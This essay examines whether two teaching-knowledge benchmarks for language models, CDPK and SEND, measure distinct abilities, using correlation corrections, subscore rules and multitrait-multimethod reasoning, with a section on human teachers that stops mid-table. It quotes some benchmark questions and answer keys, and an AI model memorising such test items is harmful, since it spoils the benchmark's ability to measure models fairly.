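# Whether highly correlated benchmarks measure different things: the case of two tests of teaching knowledge for language models

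## The two teaching benchmarks and the question they left open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, mostly test school and university subjects or reasoning. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) introduced two benchmarks that test knowledge of how to teach. Cross-Domain Pedagogical Knowledge (CDPK) has 920 multiple-choice questions on general teaching, and the other has 223 questions on special educational needs and disability (SEND). Across 97 models, scores on the two had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

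So high a figure makes it harder to claim that the two tests measure something in particular. Lelièvre and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared their scores with those on general benchmarks such as MMLU or GPQA, and that they could not be sure how far they had isolated knowledge of pedagogy. They might instead have measured a model's overall knowledge and its skill at factual multiple-choice questions. The same doubt applies to benchmarks of legal, medical or financial knowledge wherever the models that do well on one test do well on all the others.

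The general benchmarks are MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, taken from human exams that range from primary school to professional licensing. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor, with more answer options per question and more questions that need reasoning. GPQA has 448 questions that require roughly doctoral knowledge and are hard to answer with a web search. None of the three was designed to test teaching, but their subject matter can overlap with that of the teaching benchmarks. For example, MMLU's sources include a professional exam for psychologists, and CDPK's question on John Bowlby's theory of how infants attach to their carers could appear in either benchmark.

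### From Chilean exams to 1,143 questions

The questions come from the ECEP, a Chilean state exam that tests teachers on their subject and on how to teach it. A teacher who fails twice can lose seniority or even their job. Lelièvre and colleagues extracted 9,978 questions from 192 exam papers set between 2017 and 2023, for every level from early childhood to adult education. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, transcribed the papers that existed only as scans and translated all the questions into English. A bilingual reviewer checked a small random sample from each paper. The ministry reuses questions from year to year, so the team also used a text-matching program to remove near-duplicates.

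An expert in pedagogy then reviewed the questions by hand and removed those that were ambiguous, badly translated or specific to Chile. The expert also removed questions that tested subject content with no educational context. Removing these content questions is the main reason CDPK tests pedagogical knowledge (how to teach and assess) rather than content knowledge (the mathematics or history itself). The removed questions would make a natural comparison group.

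For the last cut, the team ran the draft set through 36 models and found that about 10% of the questions were each answered wrongly by nearly all of them, typically 31 of the 36. On inspection these questions had grammatical errors, ambiguous wording or more than one defensible answer, and the team removed them. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but if experienced teachers know things that no language model has picked up, questions about those things would fall in the same 10% and could have been removed too. Question-by-question results for teachers would help to tell flawed questions from hard ones, but none are available.

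Of the 1,143 questions left, the 223 on special education became SEND. The team kept them separate because they involve specialist knowledge that schools do not usually expect of a mainstream teacher.

One CDPK question, on preschool science, gives the learning objective that children should communicate basic properties of natural things, such as colour or texture. Four children are playing: Santiago draws stones of different sizes, Pablo sees his reflection in a spoon and comments on it, Maria collects leaves in a basket, and Soledad rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly". The task is to pick the child who has met the objective, and the answer is Soledad. A careful reader with no training in teaching could probably find the answer by comparing each child's actions with the wording of the objective. For example, a spoon is not a natural thing, and collecting leaves communicates nothing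 about them.

A SEND question describes Rodrigo, a restless preschooler at a special language school who leaves tasks unfinished, gets up from his seat and hides his classmates' things. The options for where support should focus are social, health, cognitive and emotional, and the official answer is cognitive. Many lay readers would pick social or emotional. Careful reading helps less here because the official answer seems to depend on the convention of classifying attention as cognitive.

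### How the models scored

Every model received three solved questions from the same subject area, then the real question, then an instruction to reply with one letter. The solved examples do not count towards the score, which leaves 899 scored questions in CDPK and 220 in SEND. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%.

CDPK scores change little when the test is repeated. Lelièvre and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of eight models, and the standard deviation of a model's accuracy never exceeded 0.43 percentage points. They also moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models chose option D less often. This had little effect on the main results because the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters.

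Accuracy ran from 28% to 89% on CDPK and from 29% to 86% on SEND. Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, came last on both, and Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro came first on both. A few models from the full list give a feel for what a correlation of 0.94 looks like:

| Model | CDPK (%) | SEND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| Grok-3 | 81.8 | 72.3 |
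| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Claude-3.5 Haiku | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 28.0 | 28.6 |

The eight models rank in almost the same order in both columns, although stronger models tended to score higher on CDPK than on SEND, and weaker models higher on SEND, with the switch at about 60% accuracy. Grok-3 is the main exception among these eight. SEND has only 220 questions, so a score near 75% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

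Two details in the results feed the doubt about what the tests measure. One is that reasoning helps. Claude-3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% on CDPK when it answered directly and 85.4% when it first worked through the problem at length. A pure test of stored knowledge should not gain nearly nine points from extra thinking time. The other is that a model built for education did not stand out. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which Google adapted for learning, scored 77.3% on CDPK, and thirty models scored higher. (Google's work on LearnLM concentrated on how a tutor behaves in conversation, so a middling exam score is weak evidence either way.)

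The human baseline usually compared with these scores is a rough estimate. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that teachers would average about 50% on CDPK, based on the results of more than 25,000 teachers between 2017 and 2021. They had no results for individual questions, so they gave each question the average score of the exam paper it came from. Those exam papers also test subject content, so the estimate mixes the two kinds of knowledge that the benchmark is supposed to separate. Teachers also sit the exam only in their own subject, whereas a model answers questions on all subjects. Both caveats apply to the claim that models "beat teachers" on CDPK.

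By early 2026 the top score had risen only slightly. *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the public leaderboard as of 21 January, with about 150 models scoring from 21% to 91%. Gemini-3 Pro was first with 90.55% on CDPK, about 16 more correct answers out of 899 than Gemini-2.5 Pro got in mid-2025. Singh and colleagues also trained a model that scored 96.52%, but they appear to have trained it on the benchmark's own questions, so its score doesn't show how much models that haven't seen them could still improve.

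Nobody knows the real ceiling, since some questions with disputable answers will have survived the filter, but a newer set of exams suggests that the leading models are close to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, gave 36 model configurations 10,012 questions from teacher-entry exams in the United States, China and India. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.5% overall and 97.7% on the American papers, where the next four configurations were within four points of it. A test can hardly rank the best models when they all score in the nineties, so it is now mostly useful for comparing smaller and cheaper ones. Lelièvre and colleagues expected this, and they recommend the benchmark particularly for choosing models in places with little money or connectivity.

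### Constructs, correlations and general ability

Nobody can observe pedagogical knowledge directly. An examiner sees only the answers a person or model gives and infers the knowledge from them. The ability or body of knowledge that a test is meant to measure is called its construct. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, treat their scores as a record of performance, not of underlying competence.

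A correlation compares two sets of scores. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the scores of model $i$ on the two tests, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Three models might score 50, 60 and 70 on one test and 55, 75 and 80 on another. Their distances from the average are −10, 0 and 10 on the first test and −15, 5 and 10 on the second, so $r$ is 0.94. The spacing differs between the tests, but no model is above average on one and below average on the other. Adding ten points to every score on the second test would leave $r$ unchanged, so a correlation does not show which test is harder.

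Scores on CDPK and SEND have a correlation of 0.94. Squaring that gives the shared variance, which means that a linear relation with one test accounts for 88% of the variance in scores on the other. The remaining 12% includes anything that SEND measures and CDPK does not, along with the chance error of a 220-question test.

Whether 88% is a good result depends on what the tests are meant to measure. Two reading tests ought to agree about which pupils read well, and such agreement is evidence of convergent validity. A reading test should also agree less with an arithmetic test than with another reading test, which is evidence of discriminant validity. Convergent evidence is weak without discriminant evidence, because two tests can agree for reasons unrelated to reading. If CDPK and SEND both sample a single construct, pedagogical knowledge, then a correlation of 0.94 is a good result. But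 the team separated SEND because it needs specialist knowledge, and if that knowledge is a construct of its own, 0.94 is a poor result. Deciding between these interpretations takes more than the two scores, and requires at least a third test from outside teaching.

The exams that Li and colleagues collected provide a second case of convergence. Rank correlations between the models' results ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 for every pair of countries, despite different languages and curricula. A quirk of one country's examiners therefore cannot explain the agreement, but general ability still could, because these exams also cover literacy, reasoning and subject knowledge.

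The worry about general ability has a standard form in the study of human intelligence. Pupils who do well in vocabulary tend to do well in arithmetic too, and one statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for much of the variation across many such tests. As a rough sketch, a model's score on CDPK might be a sum:

score = general ability + knowledge of teaching + error

If the middle term were the same for every model, CDPK would correlate strongly with SEND and just as strongly with a test of tax law, because larger models trained on more text know more about both Bowlby and tax. The models would still know what Bowlby wrote, but their CDPK scores would add no information beyond what a general test had already provided.

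One result from Li and colleagues suggests that the middle term varies. They ran models from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family with extended reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning added between 4.0 and 7.9 points on questions about teaching a particular subject, but changed scores on general principles of pedagogy by no more than 1.3 points in either direction. We would not expect this difference if both kinds of question measured a single general ability. The difference may also help explain why reasoning raised Claude-3.7 Sonnet's score on CDPK, where many questions, like the one about Soledad, set the teaching problem inside a school subject. However, the result covers only one model family, and disputable answer keys could also cause a plateau on the general questions.

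### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls CDPK a valid test of teaching knowledge may mean that its questions are about teaching, that its scores rank models differently than general tests do, or that its scores predict good teaching, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A national exam for teachers supplied the questions and an expert screened them, which is decent evidence that their content is about teaching. Lelièvre and colleagues rely on this claim about content when they say that their questions test pedagogy directly even if the scores track other knowledge benchmarks. They are right, and no correlation could refute them, because a question about which activity suits a Year 2 map lesson is about teaching regardless of what its score correlates with.

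Only a comparison of scores can show that CDPK ranks models differently from general tests. For example, models with equal MMLU scores might have clearly unequal CDPK scores, in a pattern that repeats on new questions. Lelièvre and colleagues offer no data on this. If no such pattern exists, a school choosing between two models could use a general leaderboard just as well as CDPK.

To show that scores predict good teaching, someone has to watch models teach. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) describes CDPK as limited to checking whether models can pass teacher-training exams. That description is consistent with the view of Lelièvre and colleagues, who separate pedagogical knowledge from pedagogical practice, meaning what a tutor does with a pupil, and leave the link between the two to future work.

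A test can predict how well models teach without ranking them differently from MMLU, and the reverse is also possible. If general ability makes models good tutors, CDPK scores will predict tutoring well but add no information beyond MMLU scores. A test that rewarded guessing what Chilean examiners prefer would rank models differently from MMLU, but that ranking would be unrelated to how well they teach.

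## What a correlation between two tests can and cannot show

CDPK scores do not account for 12% of the variance in SEND scores. Any evidence that knowledge of special education is a separate construct has to lie in that 12%. Some of that variance is chance error, so a sensible first step is to estimate how much.

### Correcting for measurement error

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who also proposed the general factor, worked out how to do this in 1904. His method treats every observed score as a true score plus random error. Random error in one test has nothing to do with the scores on another, so it weakens the correlation between them. How much it does so depends on each test's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its scores that is not error. A test with no chance error has a reliability of 1, and a test scored by coin flips has a reliability of 0. If $r_{xy}$ is the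 observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities, the corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

For example, two tests that correlate at 0.72 and each have a reliability of 0.80 have a corrected correlation of 0.90.

Lelièvre and colleagues give no reliabilities, but their appendix lists scores on both tests for 95 of the 97 models, which is enough for a rough estimate. The standard deviation of these scores is 10.9 points on CDPK and 8.2 on SEND. For the error, a cautious starting point is the binomial formula, which treats the questions as random draws from a large pool. A model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly then has a standard error of

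$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this comes to 3.1 points on SEND and 1.5 points on CDPK. Error would therefore make up about 14% of the variance in SEND scores and 2% in CDPK scores, which gives reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.98. The corrected correlation is 0.94 / √(0.98 × 0.86), or 1.02.

No real correlation can exceed 1, and Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* recommends the usual practice of reporting such a result as 1.0. Taken at face value, that would mean SEND measures nothing that CDPK doesn't. But a result above 1 also suggests that the error estimate is too large. The binomial formula includes the luck of drawing a hard or an easy set of questions, and here every model answers the same 220 questions, so a hard set lowers all the scores together and hardly changes their order. The estimate also looks too large because the scores scatter around the best-fitting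 line by about 2.9 points, less than the 3.1 that binomial error in SEND alone should produce.

The opposite extreme is to count only the variation between repeated runs. On CDPK, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.43 points. Nobody has published the same check for SEND, but it is a quarter as long, so its scores should vary about twice as much, or 0.9 points. The table shows how each assumption affects the correlation.

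| What counts as error | Reliability of CDPK | Reliability of SEND | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs only | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| An intermediate assumption for SEND | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Full binomial error | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.02, reported as 1.0 |

Which row to use depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 220 questions, the chance involved in choosing them doesn't matter, and most of the unshared 12% is a real difference between the two sets of questions. For a claim about special education in general, we also have to allow for the other questions that examiners might have set. The corrected correlation is then probably between 0.97 and 1, and most of the 12% would be error. Question-by-question results would allow a proper estimate of reliability, and anyone could produce them by running the models again, since the questions and code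 are public.

Schumacker repeats a warning by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky that the correction does not improve the tests or their power to predict anything. A school comparing two models still has to use the uncorrected scores.

### How much the choice of models matters

A correlation from 97 models also has sampling error of its own. The standard way to find its margin, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts $r$ to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

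$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r$ = 0.94, $z$ is 1.74, and with 97 models the standard error of $z$ is 0.10. Converting the values two standard errors below and above $z$ back to correlations gives a range for $r$ of about 0.91 to 0.96.

This assumes that the models are independent, which they are not. Meta built Llama-3.2 11B by adding image input to Llama-3.1 8B, and the two have identical CDPK scores of 59.07%. Claude Opus 4 appears twice, with and without extended reasoning. The models come from 17 companies, many of which train on much the same public text. If the 97 models carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the range widens to about 0.85 to 0.98. The figure of 20 is a guess, but it is probably closer to the truth than 97.

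The range of ability among the models matters too. A correlation compares the scatter around a line with the length of the line, so a sample of similar models tends to produce a lower correlation even when the tests are unchanged. For the same reason, admission-test scores correlate less with later grades among the students a selective university admits than they would among everyone who applied. Splitting the 95 models by CDPK score gives the following:

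| Models | CDPK scores (%) | Correlation with SEND |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 28.0–88.8 | 0.94 |
| Strongest third | 77.1–88.8 | 0.90 |
| Middle third | 69.9–77.0 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Weakest third | 28.0–69.2 | 0.87 |
| Weakest third without Llama-3.2 1B | 46.1–69.2 | 0.72 |

(The middle figure is a range because it changes when a single model crosses the boundary.)

The correlation among the strongest third of models is higher than expected. Their CDPK scores are only a third as spread out as those of the full list, so the correlation should have fallen to about 0.65 if the slope and scatter were the same. One reason it didn't is that these models form two groups, and the correlation mostly reflects the gap between them. Eleven models scored at least 84.8% on CDPK and averaged 81% on SEND, while the other twenty-one scored no more than 82.4% on CDPK and averaged 74% on SEND.

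The middle third fits the theory, and it matters more in practice because it includes many of the cheaper models that a school might choose between. There, a CDPK score is a poor predictor of a SEND score. Claude-3.5 Sonnet (the October version) beat Gemma-2 27B on CDPK, 76.8% to 71.2%, but lost to it on SEND, 66.4% to 73.2%. I would not read much into this pair, since it is among the most extreme in the table and SEND's margin of error is wide. But a correlation of 0.94 across all models clearly does not mean that the tests are interchangeable for models with similar scores.

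A single very weak model can raise a correlation. Removing Llama-3.2 1B, which scored close to random guessing on both tests, lowers the correlation among the weakest third of models from 0.87 to 0.72, but lowers it across the full list by only 0.01.

### Why weak models do better on SEND

The reversal between strong and weak models could come from a difference in question difficulty, even if both tests measure the same kind of knowledge. The reversal alone therefore doesn't show that there are two kinds of knowledge, or that small models are relatively good at special education.

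Suppose one test has 100 questions of medium difficulty, and another has 40 easy ones, 20 medium ones and 40 hard ones. A weak model answers 80% of easy questions correctly, 50% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones. It scores 50 on the all-medium test and 32 + 10 + 12 = 54 on the mixed one. A strong model, with rates of 95%, 85% and 55%, scores 85 on the all-medium test and 38 + 17 + 22 = 77 on the mixed one. Although the models differ only in a single general ability, the weak model scores 4 points higher on the mixed test than on the all-medium one and the strong model scores 8 points lower, because the weak model gains more from the easy questions and the strong model loses more on the hard ones.

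The real scores fit this account. The best-fitting line is

$$\text{SEND} = 18.6 + 0.70 \times \text{CDPK}$$

so each extra point on CDPK goes with only 0.7 of a point on SEND. The line predicts equal scores at about 63%, close to the 60% at which Lelièvre and colleagues noticed the switch. Disputable answer keys would also flatten the line. If the official answer to the question about Rodrigo, the restless preschooler, is a matter of convention, then a stronger model has little advantage on it. None of this rules out a real difference in knowledge, but the reversal is not evidence of one until someone has compared the difficulty of the individual questions.

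### When a second score is worth having

Exam boards face the same problem when they decide whether to report a separate mark for each part of an exam. Each part is short, so its mark contains a lot of error. The total mark is more reliable but less specific. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed guidelines that compare the part mark and the total mark as estimates of a candidate's true score on that part.

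*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a candidate on a test for American primary teachers who got 12 of the 30 mathematics questions right, when the average was 19.4. The candidate's total score was close to average. The best estimate of the candidate's true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone and 18.3 from the total alone. Haberman's rule is to prefer whichever estimate is more accurate across all candidates. The accuracy of the estimate from the mathematics score equals that score's reliability, and the accuracy of the estimate from the total equals the total's squared correlation with the true mathematics score.

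| Part of the test | Accuracy of the part mark | Accuracy of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics mark was worth reporting. For the other three subjects, the total was a better guide to a candidate's true score in the subject than the subject's own mark. This is common. Sinharay surveyed 25 exams and found that 16 had no part with a mark worth reporting by this rule. The subjects in these exams are plainly different, but the parts were too short or too closely related for their separate marks to give dependable information.

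The rule adapts easily to the two teaching benchmarks, with CDPK in the role of the total. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of SEND. The SEND score's accuracy as an estimate of true SEND ability is $\rho$. The accuracy of the CDPK score as an estimate of the same thing is $0.94^2/\rho$, provided that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. The SEND score is therefore the better guide only if

$$\rho > \frac{0.94^2}{\rho}, \quad \text{that is, if } \rho > 0.94$$

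This puts the threshold inside the range of plausible values. SEND's reliability is 0.86 with full binomial error, which is too low to pass, but 0.99 if only the variation between runs counts, which is high enough. So for anyone interested in special education beyond these particular questions, a model's CDPK score might be a better guide than its SEND score. Small samples make the result even less certain, because Haberman's method does not account for sampling variability (*Added Value of Subscores*, 2026). Haberman also considered estimates that combine the two scores, and a weighted average of SEND and CDPK would be a sensible choice here.

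### The comparison that would decide the matter

So far the question has been whether SEND differs from CDPK. The larger doubt is whether either of them differs from a general test such as MMLU, and for that the useful tool is partial correlation. To calculate it, a researcher predicts each model's CDPK score from its MMLU score, does the same for SEND, and then correlates what is left over. If models that do better on CDPK than their MMLU scores predict also do better than predicted on SEND, the two tests share something that MMLU does not cover. With $x$ for CDPK, $y$ for SEND and $z$ for MMLU, the formula is

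$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Only $r_{xy}$ is known, at 0.94. The other two correlations are the comparison that Lelièvre and colleagues said they had not made. If both teaching tests correlate equally with MMLU, the results are as follows:

| Correlation of each test with MMLU | What remains between CDPK and SEND |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.68 |
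| 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.97 | about 0 |

If both teaching tests correlated with MMLU at 0.90, they would share a great deal beyond general knowledge, while at 0.97 MMLU would account for all of their agreement. Every value in the left-hand column would count as "a very high correlation" in a summary, so that description is too vague to distinguish these cases. The correlations have to be accurate to about 0.01, and they should come from the same models. If the correlation between CDPK and SEND were really 0.91 or 0.96, the 0.38 in the middle row would become 0.08 or 0.59.

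If the remainder were near zero, CDPK scores could still be accurate, but they would be redundant. A clearly positive remainder would be harder to interpret. If MMLU measures general ability imperfectly, some of that ability stays in both sets of leftover scores and makes them correlate. Also adjusting for MMLU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, might shrink the remainder.

Besides their subject, CDPK and SEND also have the same examiners, translator and prompt. A model that is good at guessing which option a Chilean examiner would prefer will score higher on both tests, and controlling for MMLU scores would not remove that advantage.

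### Separating the construct from the method

Agreement that comes from a shared format, source or scoring is called a method effect, and psychologists have known for a century that it can be large. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He thought this unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a starker example, in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while courtesy as rated by other children and courtesy as measured by the word test correlated at only 0.13.

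Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, models answer questions about teaching and about history, once by multiple choice and once in writing. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Teaching, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Teaching, written | History, written |
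|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, multiple choice | (0.95) | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.95) | | |
| Teaching, written | 0.85 | 0.65 | (0.90) | |
| History, written | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The two teaching tests correlate at 0.85 despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence. For discriminant evidence, this correlation must be higher than the 0.65 between teaching in one format and history in the other, and it is. A stricter requirement is that it also be higher than the correlations between different subjects in the same format. Those are 0.80 and 0.75, so it meets this requirement too, though not by much. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, which takes at least three constructs to check. The method effect raises the correlation between teaching and history from 0.65 when the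 formats differ to 0.80 when both tests are multiple choice.

If teaching knowledge were only general ability, the two figures of 0.65 would rise to about 0.85. A model's multiple-choice score in teaching would then predict the quality of its written answers about teaching no better than its multiple-choice score in history would.

The 0.94 correlation is a single cell of such a table. Without the other cells, we can't tell whether it reflects a shared construct, a shared method or both. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, which runs from agreement between very similar ways of measuring something (reliability) to agreement between very different ways (validity). CDPK and SEND have so much in common that their correlation is near the reliability end. So even if both tests measure pedagogical knowledge, 0.94 is weaker evidence of that than a lower correlation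 between CDPK and, say, expert ratings of lesson plans would be.

A test can fail to measure something distinct even when its correlations with another test are far below 0.94. The classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which Robert Thorndike compared in 1936 with a test of general mental alertness. Both had subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as highly with the general subtest of the same type: 0.31 for memory, 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary. A person's score for recognising mental states from words predicted their ordinary vocabulary better than their memory for names and faces. Every correlation in the table was modest, but their relative sizes gave no sign of a separate social intelligence.

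The choice of other constructs in the table also matters. Campbell and Fiske note that researchers can show a construct to be distinct only from the alternatives they test. Even if CDPK proved distinct from MMLU, it might still mostly measure careful reading, which seems to help in answering the question about Soledad and the seeds.

Choosing the alternatives requires some theory of what pedagogical knowledge is and what it should relate to. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of such expected relations, and that a test is valid to the extent that its results match the network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this approach for language models and notes that it is easy to run another benchmark on the same models, whereas psychologists struggle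 to give the same people dozens of tests.

For pedagogical knowledge, the network might predict that CDPK scores correlate more closely with scores on a British teaching exam than with scores on a tax law exam, and that giving a model textbooks on teaching raises its CDPK score more than its MMLU score. It might also predict a high correlation between CDPK and SEND, since a special-needs teacher uses most of what other teachers know, or a lower one if special education is a separate specialism. Researchers would do better to choose between the high and the lower correlation before seeing the scores.

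### Two names for one thing

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley described what is now called the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. His main example was intelligence and school achievement, which the tests of the day could barely distinguish. The problem persists in the psychology of work, which *Read My Lips* (2025) criticizes for accumulating an abundance of constructs, many of them highly similar. AI benchmarks could easily develop the same problem, because naming a new ability takes much less effort than showing that models differ in it.

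Researchers have not agreed on a correlation at which two constructs should be treated as one. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, found that researchers generally accept corrected correlations below 0.8 and worry about those above 0.9. They differ on values in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while another criticised grit as redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84. Rönkkö and Cho suggest using the upper end of the 95% range for the corrected correlation. They call the problem marginal if that figure is between 0.8 and 0.9, moderate between 0.9 and 1, and severe if it reaches 1.

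On this scale, CDPK and SEND have at least a moderate problem as tests of separate constructs. The problem becomes severe if SEND's reliability is about 0.93 or lower, even if all 97 models count as independent. (Rönkkö and Cho would estimate the correlation from individual answers, so this is only an approximation.)

Questions that depend on both constructs can inflate the estimated correlation between them. In simulations by Rönkkö and Cho, two constructs had a true correlation of 0.70, but the estimate rose to 0.82 when the analysis ignored that one item depended on both, and to 0.89 when there were two such items. Many SEND questions probably depend on general teaching knowledge as well. The question about Rodrigo is set in a special classroom, but any teacher has to decide what kind of support a distracted child needs.

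Even a correlation of 1 would not make two quantities identical. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which they say can correlate above 0.99 in a population. The two differ by definition and have different causes and consequences, so a researcher may have good reason to measure both. A low correlation also does not prove that two instruments measure different things. If one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below, their readings correlate at about 0.45, although both measure temperature.

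The example that best fits language models is a researcher who wants to separate the effects of hair colour and gender but recruits only blond men and dark-haired women. Hair colour and gender correlate perfectly in this sample, so no statistical correction can separate them, and the researcher has to find some dark-haired men. The models in the CDPK table may be a similar sample. If developers who add training text add more on every subject, the models trained on the most text about special education will also have been trained on the most about general teaching and tax law. The two kinds of teaching knowledge could then rise together across the table even if they were entirely separate inside each model. Testing this would require models trained on a great deal of text about special education and little else about teaching, which no company had a reason to build.

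## Whether teaching knowledge is separate from subject knowledge in human teachers

Some teachers study university mathematics for years, while others study much less of it but a similar amount of teaching method. This contrast, which the language models lack, lets researchers look for people who are strong in one kind of knowledge and weak in the other. Their results are the main reason to expect that a test such as CDPK could measure something distinct from subject knowledge.

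### Shulman's distinction

Most of this research starts from a distinction that Lee Shulman, an educational psychologist at Stanford, drew in *Those Who Understand* (1986). The paper compares American tests for teachers from two periods. California's 1875 exam for primary teachers gave only 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching. By the 1980s, many states instead judged teachers on lists of skills, such as classroom management, that left out knowledge of the subject.

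Neither approach covered the knowledge that connects a subject with how to teach it. A biology teacher needs to know how photosynthesis works, but also how children tend to misunderstand it and which explanations help. Shulman called this pedagogical content knowledge. It differs from content knowledge and from general pedagogical knowledge, such as how to organise a class in any subject. Shulman argued that an exam in pedagogical content knowledge could distinguish a biology teacher from someone who had only a biology degree. CDPK includes questions on both pedagogical content knowledge and general pedagogical knowledge, so evidence about either is relevant to it.

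### Primary teachers in California

Hill, Schilling and Ball (2004) wrote 138 multiple-choice questions for *Developing Measures of Teachers' Mathematics Knowledge for Teaching* and spread them over three versions of a test. Primary teachers at mathematics institutes in California completed 640, 535 and 377 copies of the three versions.

Some of the questions need only ordinary mathematics, such as which power of ten equals 1. Others are about pupils. In one of these, a teacher wants an exercise that will show whether pupils can put decimals in order, and has three lists to choose from:

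- 0.5, 7, 0.01, 11.4
- 0.60, 2.53, 3.14, 0.45
- 0.6, 4.25, 0.565, 2.5

A pupil who ignores the decimal points will still order the top two lists correctly, so only the bottom list exposes the mistake. In interviews, many people who had never taught the topic, including mathematicians, saw no difference between the lists.

The team then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same people tend to get right. To test the rival explanation that one general mathematical ability lay behind all the answers, they let every question depend on a general factor and one specific factor. The general factor accounted for 67% to 77% of the variation that the factors explained together. The specific factors mattered most for questions about algebra and about pupils' thinking, typically accounting for 25% to 47%. For questions about number and arithmetic, they accounted for 5% to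 30%, mostly from tasks such as explaining a rule or judging a pupil's unusual method.

The groups also changed from one version to another. On one version, 9 of the 14 questions about pupils' thinking formed a separate group. On the other two, most such questions grouped with the arithmetic or algebra questions, and a separate group appeared only after the team dropped algebra from the analysis. Hill and colleagues suggested that knowledge of algebra and knowledge of pupils happened to be correlated among the people who took those versions. They warned that two different abilities can look like one in a sample where they are strongly correlated, but appear separate in another sample.

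Researchers disagree about what these results show. Hill and colleagues concluded that teaching mathematics takes more than the mathematics an educated adult knows. But *Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress* (Baumert, Kunter and colleagues, 2010) describes ordinary and specialised mathematical knowledge as indistinguishable in the same data. The evidence that specialised mathematical knowledge is separate looks weak. The evidence is better for knowledge of pupils' thinking, though *Unpacking Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Hill, Ball and Schilling, 2008) reported only "partial success" in measuring it.

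### German teachers, with the same tests and different results

A German project called COACTIV produced a clearer separation. Krauss, Brunner and colleagues (2008), in *Pedagogical Content Knowledge and Content Knowledge of Secondary Mathematics Teachers*, tested 198 teachers of tenth-grade classes with 34 open-ended questions. Thirteen were on mathematics, such as whether 0.999… equals 1 and why. The other 21 were on teaching it. For example, teachers had to explain in as many ways as possible why −1 times −1 is 1, or sketch a parallelogram whose area pupils might fail to work out. (Pupils struggle when the foot of the height lies outside the shape.)

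The team used a statistical model to estimate the latent correlation, which, like Spearman's, is corrected for measurement error. They estimated it for all the teachers together and then by type of school. The Gymnasium is the academic track of German secondary education, and its teachers study about a third more mathematics at university than teachers in the other tracks.

| Teachers | Number | Latent correlation | Reliably below 1? |
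|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198 | 0.79 | Yes |
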